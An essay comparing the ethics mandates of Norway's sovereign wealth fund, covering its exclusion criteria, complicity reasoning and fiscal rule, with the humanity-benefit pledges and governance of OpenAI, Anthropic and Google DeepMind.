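# What AI developers pledged to benefit humanity can learn from the ethics mandates of sovereign wealth funds

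## The funds, their ethics rules and the AI developers' pledges

A sovereign wealth fund is an investment fund owned by a state. Many began with revenue from oil, gas or minerals. Because that revenue will end one day, the government invests part of it in shares and bonds, spends some of the return, and keeps the rest invested for today's children and later generations. The fund managers' main job is to earn as much as they can at a level of risk the state accepts.

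Some states have given their funds a second duty, which is not to profit from grave wrongs done to people who will never receive any of the money. Applying this duty requires rules on which wrongs count, how closely a company must be involved in them, who investigates and who decides. An ethics mandate is a set of binding rules that define which ethical duties an institution has beyond its financial or technical goal, and who applies them.

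Three leading developers of artificial intelligence (AI), OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, have made pledges that are at least as broad, each declaring that it works for the benefit of humanity. It is much less clear what such a pledge rules out or who judges whether the company has kept it. The funds have dealt with both questions for a couple of decades. Norway's fund has the longest published record of applying ethical rules to named companies, so most of the evidence comes from there.

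### Norway's fund and the bodies around it

The Government Pension Fund Global (GPFG), which Norwegians call the Oil Fund, is the largest sovereign wealth fund in the world. It was worth 22,014 billion Norwegian kroner (NOK) on 30 September 2026, according to the public broadcaster NRK's *Negativ avkastning for oljefondet i tredje kvartal* (2026). Asharq Al-Awsat's *Norway Sovereign Wealth Fund Loses Over $30 Bn in 3rd Quarter* (2026) puts this at more than $2 trillion, after the fund's value fell by NOK 670 billion in the third quarter. The fund invests in more than 7,000 companies in nearly 70 countries, according to the Norwegian School of Economics (NHH) article *Norges Bank could take on greater responsibility for Oil Fund ethics* (2026).

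The Norwegian Ministry of Finance estimated in *The Government Pension Fund 2026* (2026), its white paper to parliament, that transfers from the fund would pay for about 27 percent of the central government's 2026 budget. A fiscal guideline ties withdrawals over time to the fund's expected real return, about 3 percent a year, so that later generations inherit the capital.

The Ministry chooses a benchmark index for the fund, made up of thousands of shares and bonds, with 70 percent of the value in shares. Norges Bank, the central bank, follows that index closely. About 97 percent of the fund's value comes from the money paid in and the return on the benchmark; the Bank's own choices have added an average of 0.12 percentage points a year over two decades. The fund therefore owns a little of nearly everything by default, so an ethical rule works by excluding companies, and somebody has to give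 a reason for each exclusion. Exclusions also have a drawback, at least in theory, since the Ministry warns that more restrictions may raise the fund's risk without raising its expected return.

The Norwegian people own the fund, according to Norges Bank Investment Management (NBIM)'s *Government Pension Fund Global Half-year report 2026* (2026), and the Government and the Storting, Norway's parliament, represent them. The Storting endorses the decisions that matter most for return and risk, as well as the framework for responsible investment. The Ministry of Finance has formal responsibility for the fund. It sets the strategy, issues the management mandate and adopts the ethical guidelines. Norges Bank runs the fund within that mandate through NBIM, its investment arm. The Ministry stays out of decisions about individual investments, partly because buying into companies and voting at their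 meetings takes detailed knowledge of them, and partly because it worries that foreigners may take the fund for an expression of Norwegian foreign policy.

The Council on Ethics is separate from this chain. It is an independent body of five members and manages no money. According to the Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *The Council on Ethics*, the government established it by royal decree on 19 November 2004 to evaluate whether investments in particular companies are inconsistent with the ethical guidelines. The guidelines' product-based criteria concern what a company makes, such as tobacco or nuclear weapons, and their conduct-based criteria concern how it behaves, such as whether it takes part in serious human rights violations. Until November 2025 the Council could recommend exclusion, which bars the fund from owning a company's shares or bonds. The Ministry then suspended that power pending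 a commission's review of the rules, and for now the Council only informs Norges Bank of companies that the Bank might engage with as a shareholder.

The Ministry insists that the fund is "not a policy tool for pursuing objectives other than long-term saving". The fund's ethical rules are consistent with this if they limit how it may earn its return, rather than give it further goals. For example, the rule on nuclear weapons is that Norwegians should not own a share of the business through the fund, and it does not require NBIM to reduce the world's stock of these weapons.

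The commission, led by the former central bank governor Svein Gjedrem, reported in October 2026 and described the arrangement a little differently. According to the summary NHH published, the fund has two ethical obligations. It should be a responsible financial investor that contributes to the welfare of present and future generations, and it should seek to avoid companies that pose an unacceptable risk of contributing to or being responsible for serious ethical breaches. On this account, earning the return is itself an ethical duty. That makes the conflict harder to dismiss, because an exclusion that lowers returns leaves less money for people to whom the fund also owes a duty.

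Unlike Norway's, most sovereign wealth funds have no ethics council. Three other cases are useful for comparison. The New Zealand Superannuation Fund, or New Zealand Super, invests public money to help pay for the country's future state pensions. Sweden's AP funds are buffer funds that support the public pension system when contributions fall short. The Alaska Permanent Fund belongs to a US state rather than a country. It invests part of Alaska's oil revenue, and its earnings have paid for a yearly dividend to residents.

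### What the developers have promised

OpenAI's *Our structure* gives the organisation's mission as "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". (Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do.) OpenAI promised more on its tax form for 2022, where it gave its mission as building AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The Fletcher School's *Does AI Serve Society or Shareholders?* reports that the form OpenAI filed in late 2025 omits both the word "safely" and the clause about financial return.

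Anthropic's pledge is in its corporate charter, which commits the company to developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly, "for the long-term benefit of humanity". The company quotes this on the cover of its share prospectus, *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The wording has changed here too, though less. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) looked through the company's certificates of incorporation and found that the first, from 2021, gave the purpose as "the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". Every later certificate up to 2024 refers instead to the long-term benefit of humanity.

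Google DeepMind's pledge appears less prominently, in a statement that DeepMind Technologies Limited, the British company inside the group, must publish each year on how its directors took account of employees, the community and other interests. In the statement for 2024, DeepMind gives its mission as "to build AI responsibly to benefit humanity" and to improve billions of lives.

The developers' pledges state goals but name no product, customer or act that the company must refuse, whereas Norway's guidelines name tobacco and nuclear weapons. The developers do have use restrictions, which bar anyone from building, selling or using their systems for stated purposes, but they keep these in separate policies that they write and revise themselves. A board could also sincerely cite a pledge to benefit everyone either for releasing a model early, so that people get the medical advances sooner,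 or for holding it back.

### What a public benefit corporation is

OpenAI's operating company and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations. In an ordinary American corporation, the directors answer to the stockholders, who alone can elect, remove or sue them. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, used Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter as an example in an Associated Press story that ABC News ran as *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026). Musk's offer was so far above the valuation by Twitter's advisers that, Gadinis said, the directors would have breached their duties to stockholders by refusing it, even if they had thought him the wrong person to police public debate.

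The directors of a public benefit corporation have more discretion. Delaware law requires them to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a specific public benefit named in the company's charter. If Twitter had been a public benefit corporation, its directors might have had to consider more than the price.

However, the law does not specify how much weight each interest gets. Anthropic wrote in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, when it announced its governance design, that the public benefit corporation form gives the board "legal latitude" to count the public's interests but does not make directors accountable to the public or align their incentives with it. Outside experts similarly interpreted Anthropic's later filings, telling the Associated Press that the company has wide leeway to decide how to measure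 its benefit to society. There is also little experience to draw on. The listed public benefit corporations that ABC News names are the eyewear company Warby Parker, the insurer Lemonade and the software developer Veeva Systems, all far smaller than either AI company.

I​n legal form the three developers now look like this:

- **OpenAI** began as a nonprofit in 2015 and added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. Since October 2025 the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, has controlled a public benefit corporation called OpenAI Group PBC, whose directors it appoints. When the restructuring closed the Foundation held 26 percent of the shares, Microsoft roughly 27 percent, and employees and other investors the remaining 47 percent.
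- **Anthropic** is a single public benefit corporation, which set out plans to list its shares in a prospectus of November 2026. A separate body of trustees without a financial interest in the company, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects a majority of the board. Under the prospectus, Anthropic is to issue one special share to a company of its seven co-founders just before the offering closes, and that share carries 50.1 percent of the votes on most other questions.
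- **Google DeepMind** is a unit of Google, formed in 2023 when Google DeepMind brought together the original DeepMind and Google's Brain team. Its parent, Alphabet, is an ordinary listed corporation. Since August 2026 its head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, has reported directly to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and Alphabet, as Hürriyet Daily News' *Turkish engineer named to lead Google DeepMind* reported.

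Google DeepMind's pledge therefore has the least legal backing. No charter obliges Alphabet's directors to weigh humanity's benefit against profit. Google made a similar pledge in its 2004 prospectus, which included the motto "Don't Be Evil", but the motto had no legal force there.

### Why compare them

The funds and the AI developers both claim to act for a vast group of people who cannot supervise them. A Norwegian born in 2060 has no say in what Norway's fund buys this year, and a farmer in Malawi has no say in what OpenAI releases.

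The fund and the AI developers are also both rewarded for success at something other than ethics. The Ministry judges Norges Bank on return after costs, and in 2025 the Bank's return was 0.28 percentage points below its benchmark. No equally precise figure exists for the wrongs the fund avoided. The AI developers have to satisfy investors and keep up with competitors, and public benefit is likely to be far harder to measure than profit. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told the Associated Press that the real test comes when the public benefit "becomes costly". She also wondered whether Anthropic and OpenAI would rethink their guardrails if they lost customers to Chinese models with fewer restrictions.

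The comparison between the GPFG and AI developers has limits. The fund holds minority stakes in 7,000 companies that other people run, and it can usually drop one with little effect on the fund as a whole. An AI developer that refuses a use gives up revenue and may fall behind a rival, but because it makes the product itself, it has far more control over the harm than a shareholder does.

A second and probably more important difference is that Norway's ethical rules come from outside the institution that has to obey them. The Ministry adopts the rules, the Storting endorses the framework, and the Bank that earns the return cannot rewrite them. The AI developers, by contrast, drafted their own pledges. OpenAI is a partial exception, because the attorneys general of California and Delaware set conditions before they let it restructure. Not For Private Gain, a group critical of the restructuring,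 counts 20 concessions in its *Sept. 2026 Update* (2026). It considers the most important to be the requirement that directors consider only the mission, and not stockholders' financial interests, when making safety and security decisions. This requirement is closer to an ethics mandate than anything in the pledges, but it is incomplete because, as the group points out, OpenAI has not publicly described which decisions it counts as matters of "safety and security".

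Sovereign wealth funds are also a model for proposals to pay AI profits into a public fund and share them out. These proposals deal with who receives the money, while an ethics mandate sets rules for what an institution may do to earn it.

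## Who the beneficiaries are and who can hold the institution to its duty

In the autumn of 2002, Norway's government appointed a committee under Hans Petter Graver, a law professor at the University of Oslo, to propose ethical guidelines for the country's sovereign wealth fund. The committee reported on 25 June 2003, and the guidelines took effect on 1 December 2004, according to the Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *The Graver Committee and Ethical Guidelines* (2007). Before it could propose any rules, the committee had to work out what the fund owed and to whom.

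The Norwegian government's *The Petroleum Fund*, the English version of the committee's report, starts from the awkward fact that many of the people the fund serves "cannot choose its manager" because they belong to future generations. The committee then sorted obligations by relationship. Everyone owes every human being certain things, above all respect for basic rights, and a stranger's claim to these is as strong as a relative's. People owe something more to those they have a particular tie to, such as descendants and fellow citizens.

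The fund therefore has two obligations. It owes present and future Norwegians a good long-term return, and it owes all human beings a duty not to contribute to grossly unethical conduct. Because the fund invests only abroad, the second obligation mainly protects foreigners.

The committee deliberately kept the duty to foreigners narrow. It accepted that Norway might have a special obligation to fight poverty, but thought this concerned how the state spends oil money, not how it manages the savings. So a Bangladeshi textile worker can expect the fund not to take part in abusing her, but she can't expect it to make her better off. A pledge to benefit all of humanity, by contrast, offers everyone the kind of claim that the committee reserved for Norwegians, and it is much harder to tell when a company has broken such a pledge.

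The Norwegian government's (2004) guidelines put the two obligations side by side as premises, but the Government Pension Fund Act, now in force, ranks them. As the government summarised the Act in the mandate for its recent review, *Vedlegg II til kongelig resolusjon 7. november 2025* (2025), the aim is the highest possible return at acceptable risk, and the fund must be managed responsibly within that frame. The Gjedrem commission again spoke of balancing the two, perhaps unsurprisingly, since one of its nine members, the NHH economist Alexander Cappelen, also wrote the appendix on ethical theory for Graver's committee.

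### Rules that people accept for different reasons

Norwegians disagree about ethics, and nobody knows what their great-grandchildren will think. The Graver committee therefore looked for an overlapping consensus, the philosopher John Rawls's term for norms that people accept for different reasons. For example, a Christian may think theft is wrong because it breaches a duty, while a utilitarian may think so because a society of thieves would be less happy.

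The committee based the rules on international standards: the UN Global Compact, a set of principles for business, and the guidelines of the International Labour Organization and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). It decided against deriving them from Norwegian policy because policy comes out of compromises that shift over time, and some of Norway's foreign policy serves the country's own interests.

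This method produces few absolute bans. The committee struggled to think of any categorical rule that a majority would support. Most people accept exceptions even to the duty not to kill, as the argument over the Iraq war had just shown. But people broadly agree that some wrongs are so grave that they should avoid involvement in them unless they have a very good reason not to. The committee therefore weighed how serious the wrong is and how closely the fund is linked to it, and saw a stronger case for avoiding makers of cluster bombs than for avoiding companies that waste natural resources.

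Norges Bank Investment Management, the fund's manager, described the exclusion criteria as stable in *The consultation on the ethical guidelines* and attributed that stability to this consensus. The criteria are less stable now that the Gjedrem commission wants to exempt some companies from the ban on nuclear weapons producers. The exception would cover companies based in nuclear-weapon states that are allied with Norway and belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

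Sigve Tjøtta, an economist at the University of Bergen, raises a more basic objection in *Fra ekspertetikk til folkemoral* (2026). Tjøtta points out that children learn that stealing is wrong from a parent's stern voice and not from Kant or Bentham, so agreement on theft does little to support ethical theory. Experts apply an agreed principle to a particular company by comparing the company with cases that people have already settled. This is casuistry, and Tjøtta argues that a clever enough casuist can justify almost any decision. When the fund dropped the machinery maker Caterpillar in 2025, the finance minister, Jens Stoltenberg, feared that the same reasoning would exclude every large technology company. Tjøtta would rather have randomly drawn juries decide which companies to exclude.

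Tjøtta also reports some evidence on the other side. Albert Jonsen and Stephen Toulmin served on an American medical ethics commission in the late 1970s and noticed that a rabbi, a Catholic priest and an agnostic could agree on the best treatment in a given case while disagreeing about why. So people can agree on cases even when they disagree on principles. It is doubtful that this carries over to shareholding, because most people have some experience of illness but very little of deciding when a shareholder shares the blame for a company's conduct.

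### A number for future Norwegians

Norway has put much of what it owes future generations into a fiscal guideline, which sets spending from its fund at 3 percent a year, the fund's expected return after inflation. When politicians overspend, economists can use that figure to object on behalf of people who aren't born yet and can't object themselves.

Take a fund worth 100 that earns exactly that. If the government spends 3 percent each year, the fund is still worth 100 after thirty years, and after three hundred. If it spends 5 percent of the fund's value each year, the fund shrinks by 2 percent a year, and after thirty years it is worth

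100 × 0.98³⁰ ≈ 55.

Over those thirty years, the bigger spenders take out about 114 in total, against 90 under the 3 percent rule. But because they take 5 percent of a shrinking fund, the yearly payout is below 3 from the twenty-seventh year onwards, and all later beneficiaries get less than the rule would have given them.

The fund held NOK 21,268 billion at the end of 2025. Three percent of that is about NOK 638 billion, which anyone can compare with the budget. The Norwegian government's 2026 white paper adds that withdrawals in a normal year should be well below 3 percent, to leave room for extra spending in a deep recession or after a fall in the fund's value.

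An outside body, the Advisory Council for Fiscal Policy Analysis, also checks each year whether the government's fiscal policy follows the rules. Its seven members signed the *Uttalelse 2026* (2026) in February. MojaNorwegia's *Experts Criticize Norway's Budget. They Calculate How to Save 40 Billion Kroner* (2026) reported that the council drew attention this year to the one-off revenue behind the 2026 budget, including the reversal of more than NOK 5 billion in loss reserves. A numerical rule evidently doesn't stop politicians from looking for ways around it, but it makes those attempts easier to spot.

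The 3 percent is also only an estimate. Until 2017 the government used 4 percent. If it spends 4 percent for thirty years and the fund earns 3, a fund of 100 ends up at about 74, with every budget along the way in line with the guideline. And the guideline is a political commitment, so no grandchild could take a finance minister to court over it. (Some other funds have broken their promises to future generations outright.)

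### No number for foreigners

Norway has no comparable measure for the wrongs its fund should avoid. It could count exclusions, but a rising count might mean either that the Council on Ethics had become stricter or that companies had become worse. Harm prevented would be a better measure, but nobody can observe it. The Graver committee conceded that owning or selling a share has no direct effect on a company's flow of capital, so the fund's measurable effect on most abuses is likely to be close to zero. The duty rests on not taking part in abuses, and somebody has to judge company by company whether the fund is doing so. In the Norwegian government's *The Government Follows Up on the Parliament's Decision Regarding the Ethical Framework*, Stoltenberg called it "increasingly difficult to draw a clear line" on what counts as a contribution.

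Norwegians seem willing to accept somewhat lower returns to stay out of such abuses. Norsk Folkehjelp, an aid organisation that campaigns for stricter rules, cites a Respons Analyse survey in which 73 percent would rather the fund earn a little less if this helps avoid human rights violations. However, Norges Bank couldn't derive a rule from "a little less" because it doesn't specify an amount.

The foreigners have no vote in Norway and very few ways to complain. One is through the contact point that Norway, like other OECD members, maintains for complaints under the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies. In 2013 the contact point upheld a complaint by Indian, South Korean and European groups over the fund's stake in the steelmaker POSCO. It faulted Norges Bank for having no general strategy on human rights risks in the companies it invests in, but had no power to order the Bank to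 act.

The 2001 act that set up New Zealand Super instead requires its managers to invest on a prudent, commercial basis while "avoiding prejudice to New Zealand's reputation as a responsible member of the world community". This standard is practical because Parliament doesn't need to list the wrongs or amend the law when world opinion changes. But the duty protects the state rather than the victim, since a mine that poisons a village does New Zealand's reputation no harm if no journalist ever visits, while a lesser offence may do a lot if it makes headlines. Graver's committee also worried about Norway's reputation, but treated it as one extra reason to act and based the duty on the rights of the people affected.

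AI developers have a strong commercial interest in their reputations, so to some extent they already behave as if they were under a clause like New Zealand's. That interest gives them a reason to refuse uses that would look terrible in the press, but much less reason to care about harm that is spread thinly or happens in languages their staff don't read.

### Who can act for all of humanity

OpenAI's Charter, a statement of principles from 2018, includes the sentence "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." A fiduciary, such as a trustee or guardian, must put another person's interests first. Ordinarily the beneficiary can go to court if the fiduciary fails, but humanity can't go to court to enforce OpenAI's duty.

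Under Delaware's law on public benefit corporations, only stockholders who together own at least 2 percent of the shares can sue to enforce the directors' duty to balance profit against the public benefit. In a company listed on a national stock exchange, shares worth $2 million are enough if that is less than 2 percent. Under the statute, directors owe no duty to a person merely because that person has an interest in the public benefit. Even stockholders who qualify to sue will find it hard to win, because a decision stands if the directors were informed and had no conflict of interest, unless no person of ordinary, sound judgment would have approved it.

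At OpenAI Group, only the OpenAI Foundation, Microsoft and perhaps a few other large investors meet the 2 percent threshold to sue. At a big listed developer, thousands of institutions would meet the $2 million threshold, including in principle Norway's fund. But a stockholder who sues for more public benefit may well reduce the return on its own shares, so such suits will probably be rare.

State attorneys general can do more when a charity is involved. A charity has no owners to hold it to its purpose, so the law makes the attorney general responsible for doing so on the public's behalf. This is why the attorneys general of California and Delaware could demand concessions before OpenAI restructured, and why they still have authority over the Foundation. Anthropic has no charity above it. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust is a purpose trust, which serves a stated aim instead of named beneficiaries.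 Delaware's attorney general can ask a court to revoke any company's charter for abuse of its corporate powers, but that is far too drastic for a dispute over, say, releasing a model too early.

Voters in the two states elect these attorneys general, and the states together have about 40 million people, or half a percent of the world's population. The farmer in Malawi cannot vote for either official. If an AI system injures her, she may be able to sue the developer as she could any other company, but the pledge to benefit humanity adds nothing to her case.

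The foreigners whom Norway's fund is supposed not to harm have no standing there either. But Norway has written down what it owes them and appointed outsiders to raise the matter when a company falls short, and no AI developer has done both.

### What a developer's 3 percent rule might look like

The fiscal guideline works as well as it does because outsiders can see what the government spends and because the government does not set the market's return. A similar guideline for an AI developer would need a comparable figure, and all the candidates have problems.

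One option is a cap on risk. If a developer's systems carried a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe each year, the chance of avoiding one over thirty years would be 0.99³⁰, or about 74 percent. At 0.1 percent a year, it would be 97 percent. A cap would therefore protect later generations in much the same way as the spending rule does, and they would presumably care about this figure most. But economists can base an expected return on many decades of market data, while no such record exists for AI catastrophes, so the developer would largely be assessing its own compliance.

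Another is a measure of access, such as the share of people in the poorest countries who can afford the developer's best model. Outsiders could check this easily, and it best fits the words "all of humanity". But it measures how many people use the product, which may differ from how many benefit.

The most workable candidate is probably a minimum share of computing power for safety research, and OpenAI has tried one. In July 2023 it promised a new team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years. It dissolved the team less than a year later, and Jeremy Kahn reported in Fortune that the company had repeatedly turned down the team's requests and never supplied anything near that amount. The promise was specific enough that a breach could be identified, unlike the company's mission. But nobody outside OpenAI was responsible for checking, so the public learned of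 the shortfall from people who had worked there. Such a quota would need an auditor with access to the company's records and a definition of safety research precise enough to exclude other work.

None of these would cover harm to particular people, which Norway can't measure either.

### Asking the public

If no number is adequate, an institution could ask the people it serves. Between January and May 2025, fifty-six Norwegians met as the Citizens Assembly for Norway's Future to discuss how the country should use its wealth. Their report, *The Citizens Assembly for Norways Future* (2025), contains the 19 proposals that won more than 75 percent of their votes. The most radical proposal for Norway's sovereign wealth fund was to set aside a fixed percentage for investments in developing countries, with higher risk and lower returns. Members also wanted the fund to move faster towards holding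 2 percent of its value in renewable energy, up from 0.1 percent, according to Reuters' *How should Norway spend its cash?*.

The organisers chose members to match the population on age, gender, education, geography and political outlook. But seven civil society organisations, including Save the Children and Norwegian Church Aid, had convened the assembly and chosen its question, which asked how Norway could use its wealth to benefit "the world, ourselves and future generations". That wording assumed much of what the Graver committee had declined to assume. The seven organisations had no say over the recommendations and no authority to adopt them, but they promised to respond in writing within a month. In its white paper the following year, the Norwegian government still ruled out using the fund for anything but long-term saving.

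The Citizens Assembly for Norway's Future asked in its report whether the fund should give up some of its return to do good, and who should decide how much.

AI developers have also run consultations, mostly about how their models should behave. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, had about 1,000 Americans propose and vote on principles for a chatbot, then applied the idea of overlapping consensus by training an experimental model on the statements that drew support across different groups of opinion. About half of the resulting principles matched ones Anthropic had already written, and the company later added another of them, on respect for disability rights, to the rules for its commercial models. In 2025 OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people around the world about its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, and adopted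 some of the changes their answers suggested.

These consultations changed the rules for products that a great many people use. However, the company chose the questions in each case and decided which answers to accept, and neither consultation covered whether to release a powerful model or which governments to sell to. Norway's assembly, by contrast, addressed the central question of what the fund is for. To act as a check on a developer, a panel would need the right to be heard on decisions of that importance, and a public answer whenever the board overruled it.

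### The objection that a vague beneficiary licenses anything

Almost any decision a company makes will benefit someone among eight billion people and their descendants, so directors who must serve all of them can always point to someone who gained. A sceptic may conclude that in practice this duty binds them to no one. A narrower pledge, for instance to customers or to the citizens of one country, would at least be owed to people who could tell when the company had broken it.

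The best reply is that "future generations" is hardly more precise, and Norway still found a way to apply it. Its government quantified what it could and, for the rest, borrowed rules that people of very different convictions already accept. On this view, the trouble with the AI pledges is that they have nothing to connect their broad purpose to daily decisions. The breadth of the beneficiary even helps in one respect, because a company that works for all of humanity cannot argue, as one that works for a single nation can, that the basic rights of foreigners must sometimes give way.

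This seems right, but it works only if the pledge is read as a promise not to wrong anyone. The developers promised to benefit everyone, and there is still no test of that promise that a company could clearly fail.

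## What counts as contributing to harm

A promise not to wrong anyone is easier to test than a promise to benefit humanity, and since 2004 Norway has applied such a standard to the companies in its sovereign wealth fund. The fund owns small stakes in companies that might torture people or poison rivers, but it doesn't do these things itself. Often the company has only sold something to whoever did the harm. Norway therefore needed to define when a company's or investor's link to someone else's wrongdoing is close enough to count as contributing to it.

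### Holding the door for a bank robber

The Graver committee argued from a bank robbery. In the English version of its report, which the Norwegian government published, someone who holds the door open for the robber is an accomplice, even though the robber could easily have got out without help. From there the committee reached shareholding in roughly four steps:

1. Some acts are so grave that people should not take part in them without very strong reasons.
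2. A person can take part in a wrong without being needed for it, as the person at the door does.
3. Owning shares or bonds in a company that is likely to commit such acts can be a way of taking part, because the owner invests in order to profit from that company, the investment creates a lasting connection, and nobody forces the owner to invest.
4. The fund should therefore stay out of companies where the risk of such acts is unacceptable.

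The committee needed the example of the person at the door because a shareholder's money is hardly ever necessary for an abuse. It admitted that anyone who judges acts purely by their consequences would find little wrong with owning the share. But most people still blame the person at the door, even though that person's help wasn't necessary either.

The committee also held that benefiting from a wrong is not enough to count as contributing to it. A robber's children are not accomplices, although the robberies pay for their upbringing, and neither is a shopkeeper who sells more burglar alarms when burglaries go up. Nor, in the committee's view, does an investor contribute to acts it could not have foreseen or to events the company could not control.

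The committee also rejected punishment as a reason to sell. It held that the fund should leave a company only to avoid taking part in what the company may do next, and that past abuses matter as evidence of future ones. A second committee, led by the law professor Ola Mestad, later found that this standard rarely led to exclusions for corruption. Its report for the Norwegian government, *Verdier og ansvar* (2020), counted only two, although many more companies in the fund had links to corruption. Most companies tighten their controls after a scandal, and the bribes are often so old by the time police or journalists expose them that they are weak evidence of what the company will do next.

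A company that hurt people last year and has since fixed the cause can stay in the fund. This rule is reasonable for an investor that wants to avoid contributing to harm, but it does nothing for the people already hurt. The Mestad committee's draft rules softened it slightly by letting Norges Bank consider whether a company was making amends to the people it had hurt.

### Whether a share is like a door

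Tjøtta, the Bergen economist who wants juries to decide on exclusions, doubts the comparison because the robbery in the example has already happened, whereas the company's wrongdoing is only expected. A court would also want to know whether somebody threatened the person at the door, whether he knew the robbers, or whether he was just being polite.

The point about timing seems weak, since someone who agrees today to hold the door for a robbery tomorrow is already doing wrong. The missing details matter more. The fund invests freely and for profit, which makes it look worse than a polite bystander, but it usually knows far less about the company's plans than a willing accomplice knows about the robbery.

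Tjøtta's better objection is that, by the committee's own reasoning, an unethical company's customers should share the blame, since Norwegian law punishes people who buy stolen goods. Yet Norway's embassy in Pretoria buys electricity that comes mostly from coal, while the fund excludes Exxaro, which mines much of that coal. For weapons, the Graver committee's answer was that a state buys them to defend itself, while a shareholder owns the manufacturer to make money. This may justify the purchase, but it doesn't show that the customer contributes less. If anything the customer contributes more, because he pays the company, while someone who buys an existing share pays the previous shareholder.

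A shareholder might be more like a man who buys a share of the robber's future takings from a third party. The man doesn't help with the robberies, and the robber may never hear of him. Most people would still think he had done something wrong because, unlike the robber's children, he chose to profit from the crime. There is still a case for exclusion, but it rests more on the shareholder's choice to profit than on any help he gives.

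### The criteria

The Norwegian Ministry of Finance sorts the wrongs into two groups, and its *Interim ethical guidelines for the Government Pension Fund Global* (2026) keep both groups.

- The product-based criteria cover companies that make tobacco, cannabis for recreational use, or certain weapons and their key components. The weapons include nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, cluster munitions, anti-personnel mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Mining and power companies fall under these criteria too if they get at least 30 percent of their income from thermal coal or exceed fixed limits on its volume.
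- The conduct-based criteria cover companies that carry an unacceptable risk of contributing to, or being responsible for, serious or systematic human rights violations, serious violations of people's rights in war, severe environmental damage, unacceptable greenhouse gas emissions, or gross corruption and other serious financial crime. Two further criteria concern arms sales, to states that systematically break the rules of war and to states whose bonds the fund may not buy.

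The last conduct-based criterion covers any other particularly serious violation of fundamental ethical norms. The Council on Ethics has mostly used it for companies that extract natural resources in Western Sahara, and has considered it for companies involved in the American opioid epidemic. The Mestad committee thought it might also apply to wrongs in the development or use of AI that the criteria on weapons and human rights don't cover.

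Until the 2025 suspension, the fund had to exclude any company that made certain products, which covered most of those listed, but it could choose whether to exclude a company for its conduct. This makes sense because a shareholder is unlikely to persuade a cigarette maker to stop making cigarettes, but may well persuade a clothing company to inspect its factories. Also, nobody could examine the conduct of every company in the portfolio.

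### How close is close enough

"Unacceptable risk" has no numerical threshold. The Graver committee reasoned that every investment carries some ethical risk, so the fund cannot insist on companies that carry none, but it must not use this as an excuse for inaction. The fund can also act without proof that a company will do wrong, because no company has a right to Norway's money.

The Mestad committee made the threshold more precise by weighing the seriousness of a wrong against the company's closeness to it. *Values and Responsibility* (2020), the Norwegian government's English summary of the committee's report, says the fund may exclude a company over a less serious wrong when the company is directly responsible than when it contributes to someone else's violation. A company is close enough when its acts or omissions "cause, facilitate or encourage" a business partner's violation, and a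 looser link is enough if the violation is especially grave and foreseeable. The Council on Ethics notes in its ten-year review, *The Council's activities, 2015–2025*, that contributing in this sense does not mean legal complicity.

The committee used the example of a hydropower dam that drives people from their homes or ruins a river. The owner bears the main responsibility, since it in effect orders the violations. The builder and the designers must check for themselves that somebody has assessed the harm and reduced it. The suppliers of turbines, steel and cement contribute to varying degrees, depending on how essential their part is, how much care they could reasonably have taken and whether they could have foreseen the harm. A bank that finances the dam itself is closer to the harm than one that lends to the owner for general purposes, because it sees the plans and can write conditions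 into the loan.

When a company is involved in a war, the Council also asks how much the company's activities matter to the violation, and whether the company supplies products specially adapted for the conflict or contributes only occasionally. The Council gives credit for steps to investigate or prevent abuses, but has learned to ask for action plans and whistleblower reports because companies don't always follow their own policies.

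*Responsible Asset Management of Norway's "Oil Fund"* (Grova, 2026), a report for the Norwegian trade union confederation, describes a rival standard, found in the UN's principles on business and human rights and the OECD's guidelines. Under these, an investor has to act whenever a company it invests in has a link to severe harm, however small the stake and however many legitimate civilian uses the product has. This standard covers far more companies than Norway's criteria, but at first the investor only has to investigate and press the company to change. It considers selling if that fails. The Mestad committee's threshold was for selling, so it could reasonably be higher.

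### Warheads, missiles and submarines

The fund may not own companies that make nuclear weapons, but such a weapon has hundreds of specially made components, and the Council thought it would be impractical to exclude everyone who supplies one. The Graver committee had already warned that if complicity extended to the maker of a screw, almost everyone would be an accomplice and the charge would lose its force. It wanted to exclude only makers of key components. It also exempted dual-use products, which have other legitimate purposes, and the F-16 fighter, which can carry nuclear weapons but which Norway had bought for other reasons.

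The exact line mattered much more than the committee expected. The committee believed that private companies had probably stopped making key components, but in 2005 the Council decided that testing warheads and upgrading weapon systems also counted. On that basis, as Tjøtta recounts, the fund has excluded Lockheed Martin on nuclear grounds since 2013 for its part in a joint venture that maintains and tests British warheads. It excluded BAE Systems in 2018 for maintaining missiles whose only function is to deliver nuclear weapons.

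But it did not exclude companies for building the submarines that carry such missiles. The Council hired a nuclear weapons expert in 2017 to help it decide what a key component was, and in the Council on Ethics' *Consultation NOU 2020* (2020), a letter to the Ministry, it said that it had found this line hard to draw. The Mestad committee proposed to include delivery platforms that have no other use, chiefly submarines, and the government agreed in 2021. (The Gjedrem commission's proposed exception for some nuclear weapons producers would partly reverse this.)

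The deciding factor in these cases is whether the product has another purpose. This is easy to check and usually indicates what the maker intended, but it is a poorer guide to how much the product matters, because a submarine and a fighter can both deliver a warhead.

### Arms buyers, spies and mobs

Before 2021 the Council had never recommended excluding a company for selling arms to a state at war. It looked for a clear contribution to particular violations, and a manufacturer rarely knows which attacks its weapons will be used in. The Mestad committee therefore proposed a separate criterion for arms sales, which the government adopted. The Council may now rely on the buyer's record if authoritative sources show serious and systematic violations over time, for example in how an army selects its targets, so a seller can't avoid exclusion just by saying it didn't know about each attack. The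 Council must still consider what the company sold and how it tries to reduce the risk, and the committee expected exclusions to be rare.

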